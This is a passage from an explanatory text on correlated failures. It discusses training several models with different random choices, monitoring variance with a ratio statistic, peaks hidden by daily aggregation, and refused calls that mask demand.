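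More models help if the mistakes come from random choices made during training, such as a network's starting values. Developers can train several models on the same data, with new random choices each time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of a joint mistake shrinks exponentially with the number of models if two conditions hold. The method must usually give the right result for the person, and it must usually give the same result when trained on a different dataset with the same random choices.

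Meeting the second condition takes a lot of data, so dividing the data among the models is usually more efficient. Each model then learns from fewer examples, but the models' mistakes about a given person become independent. Some people are still harder to judge than others, so the models will tend to fail on the same people, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs.

### Watching the variance

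While a system runs, an operator can check whether its totals vary more than they would if customers were independent by tracking Q, the ratio from the section on small correlations. For independent customers, Q is close to 1, and when calculated from 30 daily totals it exceeds 2 only about once in 1,000 months. An average correlation of 0.0001 from everyday fluctuations raises the expected value of Q to about 101, so an alarm set at 2 would almost certainly detect it. The operator could then stop relying on the safety bound and rent more capacity.

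The same alarm would miss smaller correlations that still matter. At a correlation of 0.00000045, the highest that leaves a margin of five standard deviations, Q averages 1.45 and the alarm would go off in only about one month in 12.

A monitor can also miss a peak by measuring over too long a period. The message about cheap electricity moved a whole day's charging to midnight without changing the day's total, so a monitor of daily energy use would have missed the peak's rise from 35 to 420 megawatts. Amazon's engineers report that short spikes in traffic are often invisible in aggregated figures, and they found some by looking at the load in each second.

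Some changes come with little warning. In Floyd and Jacobson's model, adding a single router could turn completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic. In China, ordinary volatility stayed stable as the index approached the breaker's limit, even though the risk of a sudden jump was rising. A common shock that has not yet happened, as in the earlier example of 1,000 quiet days, does not show up in the variance.

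The other safeguards can hide correlation too. If the service refuses calls above 10,600, then on a day with 50,000 attempts it records only 10,600 calls handled, 6% more than usual. A monitor has to count the refused calls and identify repeated attempts by the same customer.
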